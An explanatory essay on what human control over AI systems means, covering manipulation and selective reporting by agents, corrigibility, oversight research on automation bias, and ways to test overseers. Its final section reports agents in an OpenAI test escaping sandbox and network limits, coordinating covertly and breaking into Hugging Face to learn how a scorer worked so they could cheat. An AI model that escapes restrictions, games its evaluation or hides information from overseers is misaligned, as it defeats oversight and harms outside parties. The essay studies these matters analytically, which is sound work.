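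Another approach is to judge the AI's purpose. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Paul Christiano proposed asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers "to get you to believe X", the person can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions may expose an inconsistency, and the AI would have to tell more and more lies to cover that up. The pharmacist could ask the purchasing agent the same question. Armstrong was less hopeful, because the valet could truthfully answer that he was helping the billionaire write his will.

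Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which an AI is entirely honest but gives too much weight to certain moral arguments. It could explain those arguments so clearly that the user adopted a mistaken view, and questioning the AI would reveal nothing wrong. The user would then approve of the AI's next advice by the standard it had just taught them. Christiano answered that the AI should defer to the user as they are now and change the user's values only in ways the user wants. He did not expect this to remove the risk of moral error, which people also run when they think alone. This is a fair answer, but it relies on "in ways the user wants", which is the standard the critics said a definition of control would need.

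Purpose is also hard to establish when nobody chose it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer an AI's intention from its designers, its users or the purpose of the product, or could instead ask what effects were foreseeable, as in negligence. These tests give different results in the hospital case. Nobody at the software company meant to hide failed inspections, but anyone who rewards an agent for orders that nobody cancels should foresee that it may learn to discourage cancellations.

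### A value inside the formula

Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability has the same difficulty. Obedience can be defined using only a request and a shutdown, but vigilance (asking for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse) and caution are defined in terms of the person's true utility, meaning what is good for that person.

Suppose that letting the anaesthetic order stand would save the hospital $900 but add a 2 per cent chance of a shortage. The finance director puts the harm of a shortage at $30,000, so the added risk has an expected cost of 0.02 × $30,000 = $600. The ward manager puts the harm at $60,000, which makes the expected cost $1,200. If the pharmacist knows about the risk and lets the order through, the pharmacist is vigilant by the finance director's figures but not by the ward manager's, and watching the pharmacist more closely would not settle whose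 figures are right.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and call both conditions "value-laden". Designers who already had the person's full utility function would hardly need instructions. An algorithm that required it would also defeat the purpose of corrigibility, which is to protect people when the system is wrong about their values.

Carey and Everitt reply that designers can approximate both conditions with less knowledge. To help people be vigilant, designers could have AI advisers debate a plan's merits, train the system to spell out the plan's consequences, and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lies. To encourage caution, they could reward actions whose effects are small or reversible. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, but they think the definition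 at least gives the methods a precise target.

The reply has merit because a definition can refer to something that nobody has measured, as "the shortest route between two towns" does before anyone has surveyed the roads. An inspector also often needs to know very little about values to apply the definition. In the hospital example, stopping the order is right if a shortage does more than $45,000 of harm ($900 ÷ 0.02). Two people who put the harm at $60,000 and $6 million would therefore agree that stopping it is right.

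However, the methods for keeping people informed raise the question of influence again. The definition permits a system to manipulate someone into being vigilant if the system does enough good to make up for the manipulation. For example, the agent could frighten the pharmacist into reading every order carefully by telling exaggerated stories of poisoned patients.

### Removing the motive

Some researchers try to avoid judging influence by removing the system's reason to exert it. Causal indifference does this by blocking the path in the causal diagram from the system's actions to the person's request.

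An indifferent purchasing agent would have no reason either to hide the failed inspection or to mention it. It might report whichever five facts were quickest to retrieve. To prove that the method gives a shutdown-instructable system, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an indifferent agent leaves people vigilant, which is much of what we wanted to establish. Armstrong, who has worked on indifference, thinks such techniques can at best make an AI's manipulation of people drift at random instead of moving toward a goal.

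A random walk would be a large improvement. But Byrnes points out that it rules out the help people want from capable AI in understanding things they have got wrong. A good teacher notices what a student is confused about and plans how to correct it, and so cares what the student ends up believing. The pharmacist likewise *wants* news of a failed inspection to affect the decision. To block only the unwanted influence along that path, designers would again have to say which influence is unwanted.

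Harms has suggested comparing people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. Harms offered this as a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. It could also discourage useful corrections. Suppose a salesman misleads the pharmacist into caring only about price. If the AI did nothing, the pharmacist would still care only about price, so an AI that exposed the trick would change the pharmacist's values and be penalised.

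Byrnes considers a more generous comparison, with what a person would conclude given unlimited time to reflect. That would allow for teaching. But some people might go mad if they reflected forever, and others might never reach true beliefs. Byrnes also knows of no way to train an AI to aim at something so abstract.

### Rules against deception

Rules about process look easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a system lied without knowing what anyone values. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a rule in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them toward one option. Researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in another.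 A control group read cards that also argued for one side.

When researchers told the model not to deceive, 8.8 per cent of its responses in the policy discussions contained a manipulative technique, compared with 30.3 per cent when they asked for manipulation. The instruction's effect on people was less clear. Both versions of the model changed opinions about policy more than the cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In the investment experiments, however, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs more often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind.

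These results show that a model that follows a rule against deception still has plenty of influence it could use to pursue a hidden goal. They do not show that such rules are pointless, since the better-behaved model may have persuaded people with sound arguments, which the measurements could not distinguish from manipulation. The eight techniques that the researchers counted included false promises, false urgency and appeals to guilt, but not the selective reporting of true facts, so the hospital's agent could score zero.

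Telling users about the hidden goal may protect them better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained them, and named the incentive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less toward the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people who didn't have this interface.

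That is a large effect, and a similar warning might make the pharmacist ask what the five facts leave out. But the researchers had set up the chatbot to manipulate people, whereas the hospital would first have to discover that its agent was selecting facts. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier work in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Disclosing everything would not solve the hospital's problem either. In a prototype test, a side panel listing every tactic overwhelmed the 12 participants, who rarely used it. A pharmacist given 200 facts per order would probably also be overwhelmed and rarely use them.

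Someone must therefore choose what the agent discloses, but this requires much less than a theory of human values. The pharmacist could tell the agent to report failed inspections, recalls, single-factory suppliers and anything else likely to lead to a cancellation. An auditor could then catch ordinary selective reporting by comparing a sample of reports with the full files. These measures would not help against a system that could persuade the pharmacist that failed inspections don't matter, so Armstrong's argument becomes stronger as systems become more persuasive.

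### Small effects and many possible goals

Limits on side effects seem to require even less knowledge of what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes an agent with five objectives in strict order of priority: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact (the limit on side effects), and the task. Under certain assumptions, including mild ones about human vigilance, the design also guarantees a net benefit to people.

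Honest advice can have large effects. News of the failed inspection might lead the hospital to change supplier, rewrite its contracts and alert its neighbours, while silence would change nothing. A rule that penalised all of these effects could give the agent a reason to keep quiet. Ranking truthfulness above low impact weakens that incentive, but only if "truthful" covers omissions. Designers also have to decide which effects count, because people care more about a missed operation than a cancelled order, even though both change the future.

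A more ambitious idea is to protect people's ability to pursue whatever goals they might have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of human power for AI to increase, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar one. The AI does not need to know anyone's actual goals. It considers many possible goals for each person, estimates how well the person could attain each, and combines the estimates into a figure for that person's power. It then combines these figures across people, future times, and the ways events might unfold.

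This approach handles the five facts well. A pharmacist who might want to avoid single-factory suppliers can't do so without knowing which ones they are, so hiding that fact reduces the pharmacist's power. The approach also gives the agent no obvious reason to change what the pharmacist wants, because the measure of power does not depend on those wants.

Somebody still has to choose the set of possible goals, a model of how people behave, and a rule for combining different people's power. Suppose one arrangement would give the finance director a power of 9 and the ward manager 1, and another would give each of them 4. The first arrangement scores higher if the figures are added, by 10 to 8, but the second scores higher if they are multiplied, by 16 to 9, because multiplying penalises inequality. Heitzig and Potham choose to penalise inequality and risk. Many people would agree with that choice,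 but it is an ethical judgement. People using the measure don't have to say what anyone wants, but they do have to decide which possible wants to keep open, and for whom.

### Four ways to stop a car

Even a simple command can leave the question of values open. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says, "Please stop the car!" In the last kind, the car doesn't wait for the request.

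| Kind of control | What the car does | What it must know about the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | What the words mean |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | That passengers don't want a crash |
| Aligned | Drives to a rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet | Why this passenger probably wants to stop |
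| Delegated | Stops at a gym without being asked, because exercise would do the passenger good | What is good for the passenger |

With each row down the table, the car relies less on the command and more on its own view of what would benefit the passenger. Aligned control works best for a passenger who needs a toilet. A passenger who has noticed smoke under the bonnet would want to stop on the shoulder, and would be much worse off if the car drove on to the rest stop.

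*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Ben Shneiderman's view that a self-driving car combines high automation with high human control, because the rider sets the destination and can tell the car to stop at any point. This is right if the car is under explicit or implicit control. Under aligned control, the word "stop" is only evidence of what the rider wants, and under delegated control the car may act without the command.

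Implicit control is probably what most people have in mind when they ask for a car to be under human control. It relies on the assumption that passengers would rather not die, which is a claim about what people want, but one that nearly everyone accepts. This suggests that a workable definition of control can include uncontroversial judgements about what people want and rely on commands for everything else.

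### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

Yampolskiy also uses the four kinds of control to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He claims that none of the four can provide both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty, at least in the hardest case, an AI that keeps improving itself beyond human intelligence. One can accept his classification without accepting this conclusion.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining that someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" Whether the AI obeys or not, it has disobeyed. This is a real paradox, but it shows only that no system, and no human taxi driver, can carry out every sentence that has the form of an order. Yampolskiy considers a simple tic-tac-toe program fully controllable, and adding a "disobey" command to its menu would not make it dangerous. Designers can also require obedience to only some orders. Carey and Everitt require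 it only for the command to shut down, which produces no paradox.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would be no use. This does not follow, since an accountant who shares a client's wish to pay less tax is still useful for knowing the tax code. Yampolskiy is more convincing when he objects to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". If those wishes differ greatly from what people want now, an AI that imposed them would be overruling everyone alive.

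According to Yampolskiy, implicit and aligned control trade safety against control and guarantee neither. But he accepts that people could strike a balance by giving up some capability for some control, and says that such a system could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. Most people who want AI under human control would accept that balance.

Yampolskiy would answer that there is no such thing as partial safety when the possible harm is extinction. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year does add up to a 63 per cent chance over a century. But a 0.01 per cent chance each year adds up to only about 1 per cent, so it matters a great deal how good the partial control is.

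Yampolskiy supports the case with impossibility results from other fields. One, from cybernetics, is that a regulator can't be perfect if it detects disturbances only through its own errors, because without errors it would have no information to act on. A thermostat of this kind never holds a room at exactly 20°C, but it still keeps the house warm. Results from control theory also show that some systems are uncontrollable, but the rank test distinguishes these from controllable ones, and engineers have some choice about which kind to build.

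Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky objects to claims of impossibility. Such a claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy's arguments are not that broad. They give good reason to distrust anyone who promises complete and certain control over a system far more intelligent than people, but they do not establish how much control people could have over a particular system, or whether it would be enough.

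### Which humans?

Yampolskiy's last argument is that if an AI is safe from control by malicious people, the rest of us lose control of it too, and if it isn't, we may lose much more. A password avoids part of this dilemma by letting only some people control the AI, but someone has to decide who gets the password.

Suppose a national antibiotic shortage begins. The pharmacist tells the agent to buy 90 days' stock. The software company limits all its customers to 30 days, because large orders upset suppliers. The health ministry, on behalf of the public, wants every hospital to hold no more than 10 days' stock. The agent will do what one of them wants, so *some* humans will control the result. If it buys 90 days' stock, the pharmacist controls it and the ministry doesn't. "Human control" correctly describes all three outcomes, so nobody can use that label to predict what the agent will do.

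The same facts about a system can therefore reassure one group and alarm another. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that if an AI accepts changes to its goals, someone can turn it from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves "limited private interests". It recommends deciding carefully who may change the system, through which channels, and in what ways, perhaps with the help of regulation or oversight bodies. For example, the software company might update the agent to prefer suppliers that pay the company a commission. The agent would be accepting correction as its designers intended, but the hospital would lose some control over what it buys.

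Designers can rank the people with competing claims to control. Carey and Everitt suggest that control through some democratic process might be better than leaving designers to restrict users, though a majority can make inappropriate requests too. A ranking gives the agent a definite answer, but whoever writes it has decided whose wants should prevail. Defining human control this way therefore doesn't avoid arguments about values, even if everyone agrees on what counts as manipulation.

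Naming a single person may not be enough either. Armstrong's billionaire, who is becoming senile, asks the valet to help him decide as he would have done in his prime, but his memory of himself then is flattering and inaccurate. The valet could serve the billionaire as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he remembers being, and each version of him would divide the estate differently.

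## Does authority to intervene amount to control?

Once a hospital has decided whose wishes its purchasing agent should follow, it has to put somebody in charge of the agent. It gives the pharmacist the power to cancel any order and to switch the agent off. Many rules and company policies count a system as under human control if a human can approve or stop what it does. Since at least 1950, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch, and their evidence can help settle whether that standard is right.

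### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
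- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The last two items give overseers authority, while the first three concern whether they will know when to use it. Article 14 therefore requires more than a stop button. But it only requires providers to make this oversight possible, and doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it does too little about design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a provider can warn overseers about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many orders a pharmacist must review in a morning.

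The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A purchasing agent might not count as high-risk.

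### The ironies of automation

Engineers call the pharmacist's role supervisory control. A computer makes the routine decisions, and a person watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the person is often badly placed to do this. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, often including the hardest and rarest situations.

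Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may be a novice again, yet has to take over just when the process is going wrong and needs unusual skill. Operators also need to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time.

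Operators also lose attention. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

The problem that seems hardest to fix is that people are asked to check a system whose judgement is better than theirs. A hospital might buy a purchasing agent because it forecasts demand better than the staff do, then ask the staff to check its forecasts. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task".

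Most of these problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Operators stay practised and suspicious when a system fails every day, but not when it fails every three years. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge suggested ways to make human supervision more effective. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Designers could make automatic systems fail obviously, since a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can contain it. When a failure happens too fast for any person to respond, the machine must respond by itself. Bainbridge thought nobody should build the plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

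### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that closely resembles the hospital's situation. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference pictures, then accepted or rejected each bottle. Each made 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. For half the pharmacists, the advice showed only whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a chart of the model's uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

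| Situation | Alone | With advice | With advice and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |

The advice raised correct decisions overall from 91.3 per cent to 94.2 per cent, or to 93.1 per cent with the chart. But the test of whether the pharmacists controlled the outcome is in the second row, which covers the cases where the model's error would have given a patient the wrong drug. With plain advice, licensed pharmacists approved nearly a quarter of those bottles.

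Lester and colleagues describe the uncertainty chart as a safeguard against such advice. The evidence is weak, because each pharmacist saw only two wrongly approved bottles. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the percentages mean that they caught 23 of 30 without the chart and 25 of 30 with it. The pharmacists also saw different pictures when they worked alone, so the first column is only a rough baseline.

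People seem to follow bad advice almost as readily as good advice when questions are hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same pattern.

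Article 14 relies partly on overseers being aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors in Pakistan worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports. Those who received suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the first group did worse than they would have alone. It also doesn't show how much the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

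More specific warnings did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and an accuracy rating with a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models supplied the ratings, so the method works only if those models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

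People are more likely to notice an error in an AI agent's work when it causes a visible failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed an automatic check, and sometimes contained a defect that the check did not detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar risk at work, where some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

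Some errors are harder for people to see, even when they pay attention. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom a commercial face-recognition algorithm would wrongly match at one of three security settings. The volunteers caught some of these errors, but fewer at the stricter settings. They had not seen the algorithm's decisions, so over-reliance on it can't explain the result. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are between people who look more alike. Improving a system can therefore leave its overseer with the errors that people are worst at catching.

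This also limits what a second reviewer can add. If two people each wrongly confirmed half of all false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only a quarter would get past both. But two people who look at the same pair of very similar faces are likely to make the same mistake.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

These percentages do not carry over directly to a real job. Laboratory tasks have to include many errors so that participants encounter some. Lester and colleagues used a model that was right more than 98 per cent of the time, but selected images on which it was right only 79 per cent of the time. Of every 100 bottles, 24 held the wrong drug, whereas dispensing errors in practice affect about 1.5 per cent of prescriptions.

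If 1.5 per cent of bottles held the wrong drug and the model wrongly approved 1.5 per cent of those, a pharmacist would see a wrongly approved bottle about once in 4,400 checks, compared with twice in 100 in the experiment. An average US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so this would happen there roughly once every four weeks.

Overseers probably perform worse when the cases they need to catch are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data are more likely to miss a target when targets are less common. In one of its studies, where 10 per cent of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Pooling their judgements raised the miss rate further, because each person was more likely to be wrong than right about a target. If something similar happens in a pharmacy, laboratory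 results will overstate how well its overseers perform.

Other differences point the opposite way. A hospital pharmacist knows the wards, can telephone a supplier, and has a patient's safety and a career at stake. Real overseers also do more than judge finished work. The developers whom Dhanorkar studied set limits for their agents beforehand, planned tasks with them, monitored them and reviewed the results. An hour of looking at photographs can't measure the value of that preparation, or the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which may take years. The direction of the effects should still carry over. People tend to follow advice, and they find silent errors harder to catch than visible ones.

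### What an overseer needs

Safety engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to work out where supervision could fail. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even if every part works as intended. Barrett and colleagues applied both to AI. In their simplest model, a human controller acts on a process that contains an AI system, receives feedback from the process, and relies on a mental picture of how it works.

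A control action can go wrong in four ways. The pharmacist might fail to cancel a bad order, cancel a good one, cancel a bad one after it has shipped, or suspend the agent for a day when the fault takes a week to fix. Tracing these failures through the loop shows that an overseer needs timely feedback, an accurate understanding of the system, an action that works, and enough time to take it.

The pharmacist's feedback comes mostly from the agent, which may leave out something as important as a failed factory inspection. Stock counts from the wards would give the pharmacist information that doesn't depend on the agent. The pharmacist's understanding of the agent may also be out of date. After an unannounced software change, a pharmacist who learned the agent's habits last year would look for the wrong mistakes.

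Cancelling an order works only if the cancellation reaches the supplier in time and the hospital can get the medicine another way. The pharmacist also needs enough time to find the bad orders. Suppose 300 orders arrive each day and the pharmacist has two hours to review them. If a proper check takes two minutes, the pharmacist can check 60 orders, or one in five. Even if every check were perfect, the pharmacist would miss about four out of five bad orders, unless something helped to pick out the suspicious ones.

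Doing well on one of these four requirements can't make up for failing another. If each held for 80 per cent of bad orders, independently of the others, the pharmacist could stop only 41 per cent of those orders (0.8⁴).

To have control, a pharmacist must be willing to intervene as well as able to. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but won't, because too much depends on it. The pharmacist may be in the same position once the purchasing staff have left.

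Barrett and colleagues studied only one simple arrangement in detail, and they acknowledge that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every hazard. They also give a reason not to take Bainbridge's "impossible task" too literally. Engineers have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive. Executives do this through layers of managers, without checking every decision themselves.

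### The strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows that the presence of a human decision-maker can be weak evidence of human control. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

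Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

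These statements could all be true. A person can make the final decision and still rely on old intelligence, disregard a warning or trust a machine too readily. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds or less, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people may have worked at once. To judge whether whoever approved the strike had control, we would need to know what information they had, which warnings they received, how much time they had, and whether they could have stopped it. The public cannot judge this without the Pentagon's findings.

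### Why authority still matters

Someone who accepts all this evidence might still want somebody to hold the authority, because a power that people rarely use can deter misconduct. Suppose a supplier could make an extra $1,000 by sending drugs close to their expiry date, but would lose a $50,000 contract if the pharmacist noticed. Cheating is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 2 per cent, so even a pharmacist who misses most bad deliveries can deter the supplier.

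However, deterrence affects only those who weigh the consequences, and it cannot prevent an honest error in a forecast. It can also backfire if the agent learns to avoid cancellations by hiding its errors.

Authority also establishes who has to act and answer for the result, which helps prevent a responsibility gap. A nurse who notices a strange order knows whom to call. If the hospital had given nobody the power to cancel the order, the nurse's warning could not stop it.

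It is also easier to strengthen weak authority than to obtain it in the first place. A hospital can make an overloaded pharmacist an effective overseer by sending fewer orders for review, adding independent alarms or hiring an assistant. An attentive expert with no power to cancel orders must first persuade somebody to grant it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that people's variability, which designers often regard as a liability, is an asset that most safety measures depend on. For example, a pharmacist may get round a shortage in a way that no procedure describes.

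Some supervisors do well without much help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised AI agents on websites that contained manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, although they paid less attention to the rest of the page. This caution makes sense when stopping does little harm, but a pharmacist who cancelled every unusual order for insulin might cause a shortage.

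The hospital could ask the pharmacist to judge each order first and show the agent's view only if the two disagreed, but this might not improve supervision. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 50 pharmacists who were checking pills. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct bottle, the pharmacists' trust in it fell more than when its advice was on the screen from the start. They also report that earlier studies found mixed effects on accuracy. Physicians did better when they diagnosed the case before seeing the AI's diagnosis, but veterinary radiologists did worse.

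### Testing for control

A year without cancellations can't show whether the pharmacist is reviewing the orders carefully or has stopped reading them, but a test can. Manheim and Homewood write that anyone who uses a human in the loop for effective control needs a substantive argument that the system as built achieves it. The hospital would get the most direct evidence by planting a few bad orders among the real ones on ordinary working days, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching suppliers.

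The planted orders should look normal, because overseers find obvious failures much more easily. The hospital would record how many the pharmacist stopped, and whether they did so before a real order would have shipped. It would also need to count the good orders the pharmacist cancelled, since someone who cancelled everything would catch every error.

A short test can't establish very high reliability. If the pharmacist caught all 30 of 30 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Showing that it was below 1 per cent would take about 300 catches in a row, or almost six years at one planted error a week. Planting errors more often would make bad orders less rare and so probably easier to catch. Bainbridge also warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because its operators would stop trusting it.

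The hospital therefore needs other evidence. It could ask the pharmacist to switch the agent to a different goal for a week, such as avoiding one supplier, and see whether the orders change. It could also find out who noticed each real mistake. If the pharmacist stopped three of the agent's 12 bad orders last year and the wards discovered the other nine after delivery, the pharmacist has full authority over the agent's orders but not much control.

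## One incident judged by each definition

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had full authority over the agents. It owned the models and the computers they ran on, and it could end a test whenever it liked, but it did not find out about the attack until a week after it had ended. Several organisations have since published accounts of the incident, which makes it a good case for comparing the five ways of judging control.

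### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model not intended for release drove most of what followed. The tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure the models' full ability.

Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. In May, during training, some found ways around both restrictions, and late that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in a test, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that those on call advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, the company discovered that agents had taken control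 of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again.

The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

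The agents were apparently trying to cheat. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached a solution, but it did not, so their work gained them nothing.

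OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, after an alert about agents' activity in its own systems. It connected that activity to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported the models shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

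The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. OpenAI later found that agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

### Lost control or poor security?

*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes a system that "breaks free of human control", although some experts the Associated Press interviewed saw no cause for panic. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, TIME, 2026) reports that observers considered the incident the first real-world case of a loss of control that researchers had long feared.

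The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, was more careful. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to losing control, but does not estimate how likely a severe loss is. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

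Others think the word "control" draws attention to the wrong thing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) regard the incident as mainly a security matter and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. Those methods will have to improve as agents do, so they don't consider the problem solved.

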